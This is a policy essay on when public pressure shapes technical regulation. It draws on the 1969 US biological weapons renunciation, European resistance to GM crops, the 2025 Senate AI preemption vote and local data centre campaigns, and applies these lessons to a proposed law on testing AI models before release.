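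Voters don't have to understand takeover law for public pressure to work. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper argues that voters influence a government only when it thinks they are paying attention, which they do through the news and social media. But attention doesn't always hurt business. In 2013 Swiss voters approved a measure against excessive executive pay that business associations opposed. Two years later they rejected a national inheritance tax, which the associations had described as a killer of small and medium-sized firms. Voters decided both measures, but they needed to know something about the inheritance tax to judge whether it would kill small firms.

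Detailed rules for AI resemble takeover law, since few voters take an interest in them and the companies employ many of the people who understand them. This is a problem for Leicht's advice that safety experts should settle such rules quietly instead of building a movement, because Culpepper argues that companies are strongest when politics is quiet. But other groups can use quiet politics too. Culpepper discusses research on Danish unions that do, and safety experts with good access to officials might be able to as well.

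Researchers disagree about how much anyone can control what voters notice. The Danish research centre FAOS (2021) summarises studies which conclude that no subject naturally escapes public attention, and that businesses work to keep some subjects out of public view. Culpepper replies that voters in most places care about income tax whatever anyone does. AI model testing is clearly not that kind of subject, so whether voters notice it probably depends on campaigns and accidents.

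### The end of the American biological weapons programme

By the 1960s the United States had a large network of laboratories, test sites and factories for chemical and biological weapons, and the public knew very little about it. On 13 March 1968 a jet sprayed VX, a nerve agent, in a test at Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah. Over the next few days thousands of sheep died in nearby valleys. The army at first denied any connection, but one of Utah's senators released a document confirming the test, and the army later paid for the sheep.

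In February 1969 NBC broadcast a report on these weapons. Richard McCarthy, a congressman from Buffalo, New York, watched it with his wife, who asked what he knew about the subject. He knew nothing, and he began to question the army. That spring he publicised its plan to carry old chemical weapons across the country by train and sink them in the Atlantic. In July nerve agent leaked at an American base on Okinawa and affected more than twenty people.

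Congress reacted the same summer. Wright records in *Preventing a Biological Arms Race* (1990) that the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to cut all $16 million for research on offensive chemical and biological weapons. In August, amendments to the defence bill banned open-air tests of lethal agents and required the defence secretary to report to Congress twice a year on the programme's spending.

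Matthew Meselson, the biologist who later investigated the Sverdlovsk leak, had opposed biological weapons since 1963, when he spent a summer at the government's arms control agency. An officer at Fort Detrick, the army's biological weapons centre, told him that they would be much cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was a reason not to develop them, because a country with nuclear weapons had nothing to gain from showing poorer countries a cheap way to kill millions. In 1967 he co-wrote a letter asking President Johnson to review the policy and not to use such weapons in Vietnam. According to Harvard Magazine's *A celebration of Matthew Meselson* (2018), 5,000 other scientists signed it. Johnson left the programme in place.

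Meselson had better access to the next president. Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, was a former Harvard colleague, and the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) says he and Meselson discussed the subject after running into each other at an airport. In May 1969 the administration began reviewing its policy. Meselson wrote papers for Kissinger, and the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists one from that September that he circulated privately. *The Nation* says he and a British colleague, Julian Perry Robinson, also lobbied legislators and encouraged journalists to expose government misinformation.

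On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons completely and said the United States would destroy its stocks. But he promised only not to be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons.

Wright says that Nixon's precise reasons "remain obscure". In *Biological warfare*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the biological weapons expert Jonathan Tucker finds fear of proliferation a more plausible explanation than an accident with a chemical agent. He says the Vietnam War was another likely factor. The evidence for each explanation is incomplete.

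| Possible reason | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm among the public and in Congress | The review began during the controversy, and Congress was already restricting the programme | The accidents involved chemical weapons, which Nixon kept |
| Experts' fear that poorer countries would copy the weapons | Meselson and a former Pentagon adviser both made this argument, and Meselson could reach Kissinger | Meselson had made it for years without success |
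| Doubts about military value | Planners had trouble seeing when they would use biological weapons | Secret field trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a huge scale |
| The Vietnam War | Nixon could answer his critics and still use herbicides and tear gas | This doesn't explain why he gave up biological weapons so completely |

Public alarm probably explains why the government reviewed its policy in 1969. It is a weaker explanation for the decision to give up biological weapons, because a president who only wanted to calm people down would have given up the nerve agents that had killed the sheep. The experts' argument explains the decision better because it was about weapons that a poor country could make. But the same argument had achieved little under Johnson, when fewer voters and legislators were paying attention. Meselson seems to have needed the alarm to get a hearing, and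 without him or someone like him, it might have led only to safer rail transport of the weapons.

A smaller decision shows the experts' influence more clearly. Nixon's announcement had not mentioned toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. Meselson wrote a paper on them in January 1970, and Nixon renounced them too on 14 February. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* says he did so "because of one man", though Wright mentions substantial comment in Congress about the omission. Meselson and Congress may both have influenced him, but public alarm can't have mattered much, because few voters would have known it was unclear whether toxins counted as biological or chemical weapons.

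The public was no more useful for checking the details. On the day of Nixon's announcement, Kissinger signed a memorandum allowing research into "offensive aspects" of biological agents where defence required it. Wright points out that the memorandum allowed research based on its motive rather than what it produced, which left a large grey area. The 1972 treaty also had no means of detecting secret programmes such as the Soviet one. Someone who had protested about the sheep would have had to read the documents closely to notice either gap.

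Voters may not have heard the real reason for the decision they welcomed. Tucker thinks Nixon was trying to persuade other countries that biological weapons had little military use, though the secret trials had shown otherwise. If so, the policy made Americans safer partly because their government misled everyone about how useful the weapons were.

### Modified crops in Europe

European consumers had more influence over genetically modified crops, and they used it against the advice of most scientists who had assessed the risks. The first large shipments of modified soya reached Europe in autumn 1996. A few months earlier, the British government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against the soya, and by 1999 British supermarkets were removing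 modified ingredients from their own-brand products.

The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between late 1998 and 2004. Several governments said they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing the products. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which found in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay, but by then the labelling rules were in force. Since 2015 member states have been able to ban cultivation without showing any danger to health or the environment, and more than half soon did.

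One reading is that people who didn't understand genetically modified crops defeated them. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed more than 130 research projects and concluded that modified crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. In its 2005 survey of Europeans, only 41% correctly rejected the claim that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes while modified tomatoes do. Fernbach's finding that the strongest opponents know least also fits this reading. Some of the people harmed by the mistake had no vote in Europe. Zambia refused modified American maize during a food shortage in 2002, partly because it feared losing exports to Europe.

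On the other reading, Europeans made a legitimate choice about who should control their food. Claire Marris, Brian Wynne and colleagues held focus groups in five European countries for a study published in 2001. Participants asked who needed these crops, who would profit, who had decided to introduce them and why nobody had told the public beforehand. They judged regulators mainly by how those regulators had handled infected beef. The 2005 survey also found that just over half of Europeans supported gene therapy, compared with about a quarter for genetically modified food, so they weren't simply afraid of genes. Shoppers gained almost nothing from soya that tolerated weedkiller, so it was reasonable for them to refuse even a tiny risk.

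The second reading seems right about labels, which let shoppers decide for themselves. It justifies a ban less well, because a ban takes the choice away from farmers and shoppers who want the crops, and because campaigners often defended bans with false claims about health.

Neither reading fits what happened to animal feed. European farms still import millions of tonnes of soya a year, most of it modified, and EU law doesn't require a label on the meat, milk or eggs from animals that eat it. Someone who objects to modified crops for any reason, whether health or corporate power, should object to this trade too. It has attracted far less protest than modified tomatoes did, probably because shoppers can't see it.

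### The Senate vote and the data centres

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a long budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the clause was there. State attorneys general, governors, child safety groups and musicians campaigned against it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

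The public had less power than the margin suggests. Senators had been negotiating a weaker version until shortly before the vote, and once the deal collapsed, even Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the ban, voted to remove it. State officials were also defending their own authority. But the episode fits Culpepper's theory well, because the clause made the most progress when hardly anyone had noticed it. Its opponents needed to know only that it would block state laws and put no federal rules in their place. The victory was also incomplete. That December, without needing a vote in Congress, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

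Local campaigns against data centres, the buildings that house the computers for AI, have stopped much more. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed between January and March. Data Center Watch counted 45 projects, worth $68 billion, the following quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The research firm Relae counted only cancellations and found 16 in the third quarter, worth about $64 billion, compared with seven a year earlier (McLaren, *Data center cancellations double*, 2026). Local governments refused permission for seven of the 16, zoning bans stopped four, and developers withdrew the other five.

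The two trackers count different things, so their figures can't show whether the opposition grew or shrank during the year. Delayed projects may still go ahead, and Data Center Watch sells reports on political risk, so it benefits if the risk looks large. Even so, these campaigns have clearly achieved more than any protest against AI itself. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups had risen from 396 to 833 in three months.

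The opponents mostly talk about water, air and electricity bills. One resident, Lorraine McAvoy, told local media that when a utility improves its network for a data centre, its customers pay instead of the developer. This is policy understanding, because she knew who would bear the cost without having to know what the computers would be doing.

Opponents also knew whom to pressure. A county board has a few members, who live nearby and vote on a set date, and everyone can see whether the building goes up. By contrast, most people couldn't name the official who might stop the release of an AI model, or say when that official would decide.

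In July 2026 this pressure led New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, to pause environmental permits for up to a year for new data centres of 50 megawatts or more. She told a state department to study their effects in the meantime, according to ECOS's *New York Governor Issues First Statewide Moratorium on Large Scale Data Centers*. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) found other governments imposing similar pauses before anyone had proposed a project, so that officials had time to write rules. In these cases the public demanded a stop, and specialists then worked out what to do next.

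That division of work seems sensible, but the specialists may not deliver what the protesters wanted. The state legislature had passed a farther-reaching moratorium than Hochul's, according to The New York Times' *New York Enacts Nation’s First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* (2026) reports that developers are also fighting back and have won some early victories. A company that loses in one county can try another, and blocking a new data center doesn't make the models in existing ones safer.

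### Popular but not urgent

Americans also say they want stricter control of AI itself. In a September 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In a Quinnipiac University poll the same month, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. In another question, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

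Yet in a third poll that month, 1,502 registered voters ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about. Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development* that the poll was for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician whose campaign for Congress the AI industry had opposed. The organisation presumably wanted AI to rank higher, which makes the result more believable.

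The polls are consistent with one another. People can tell an interviewer that AI needs safety standards without giving up anything else they want, but a voter has to choose one candidate for all 13 issues. Suppose 86% of voters support a testing rule and 9% oppose it, as in the Quinnipiac poll. Suppose also, using invented figures, that only 1% of the supporters would switch candidates over it, compared with 20% of the opponents, who might work in the industry. A legislator who backs the rule would gain 0.86% of the electorate and lose 1.8%, so she would do better to oppose it, even though almost everyone wants it. If 3% of the supporters would switch, she would gain about 2.6% and would do better to back it.

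A small rise in salience could therefore matter more than winning over the remaining opponents. The concern could also be about something narrower than AI in general. Nearly half of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 31% strongly opposed them, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026). Someone might vote against a data centre because of her electricity bill and still rank AI last among national issues.

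Voters who do care may also not know which party to support. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. If voters see no clear choice between the parties, a legislator can probably ignore the issue or weaken a bill without losing many votes.

### Pressure and the testing rule

Public pressure could help the proposed rule on testing AI models before release by getting the bill a vote and making it politically risky for a legislator to remove the main clause at a company's request. It could also delay a particular release while testers finish their work, much as New York paused its data centres. Supporters would need to know what to ask for and whom to ask, but not how a transformer works.

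Public pressure can also force disclosure. It led to the twice-yearly reports on chemical and biological weapons in 1969 and to labels on genetically modified food in Europe. It doesn't always succeed. Groups that demanded the text of the current American testing framework did not get it.

The public is much worse at choosing thresholds. New York's pause applies from 50 megawatts and European food labels from 0.9% genetically modified content in an ingredient, and few protesters could have judged either figure. A testing law has to define which models count as powerful, and a definition based only on the computing used in training would leave the same gap as a treaty that limited only training. Protesters would probably miss this gap, though lawyers and engineers would notice it.

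The design of the test is harder still. Testers have to decide how long to spend trying to get dangerous help out of a model, whether to test it with its safety training removed, and what result should block its release. A government could meet the demand for independent standards with a test that almost every model passes, and most of the 86% would have no way to tell that the test was too easy.

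They couldn't tell from the results, either. Suppose, again with invented figures, that companies submit 20 models a year, each with a 5% chance of being dangerous. A good test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and a bad test catches 10%, and neither blocks a harmless model. The chance that every model passes in a given year is 40% with the good test and 90% with the bad one. A year without a blocked model is therefore only weak evidence that the test is bad, and the companies and the regulator can both present it as good news.

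Pressure also tends to come after something has gone wrong. Most of Congress took an interest only after the sheep died at Dugway, and Americans were lucky that the warning came from a nerve agent, which doesn't spread from one victim to the next. Smaller harms from AI could serve as the warning, but they may draw attention to the wrong part of the rule. For example, a scandal about a chatbot and a teenager would probably lead to more tests for that kind of harm, but none for whether a model helps people work with pathogens.

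Outside specialists can make up for some of the public's lack of technical knowledge if they explain flaws in terms that voters can use. Voters can easily understand the complaint that a company chooses its own testers. It is harder to explain that the testers didn't try hard enough to get round the model's refusals, but a journalist could report that a second team spent longer on the same model and found it much more dangerous. The law could make such reports more likely by giving outside teams the access they need to repeat some of the tests and letting them publish whether they got the same results. It could also expire after three years unless the legislature renewed it, so that people would know when the vote was and whom to pressure.
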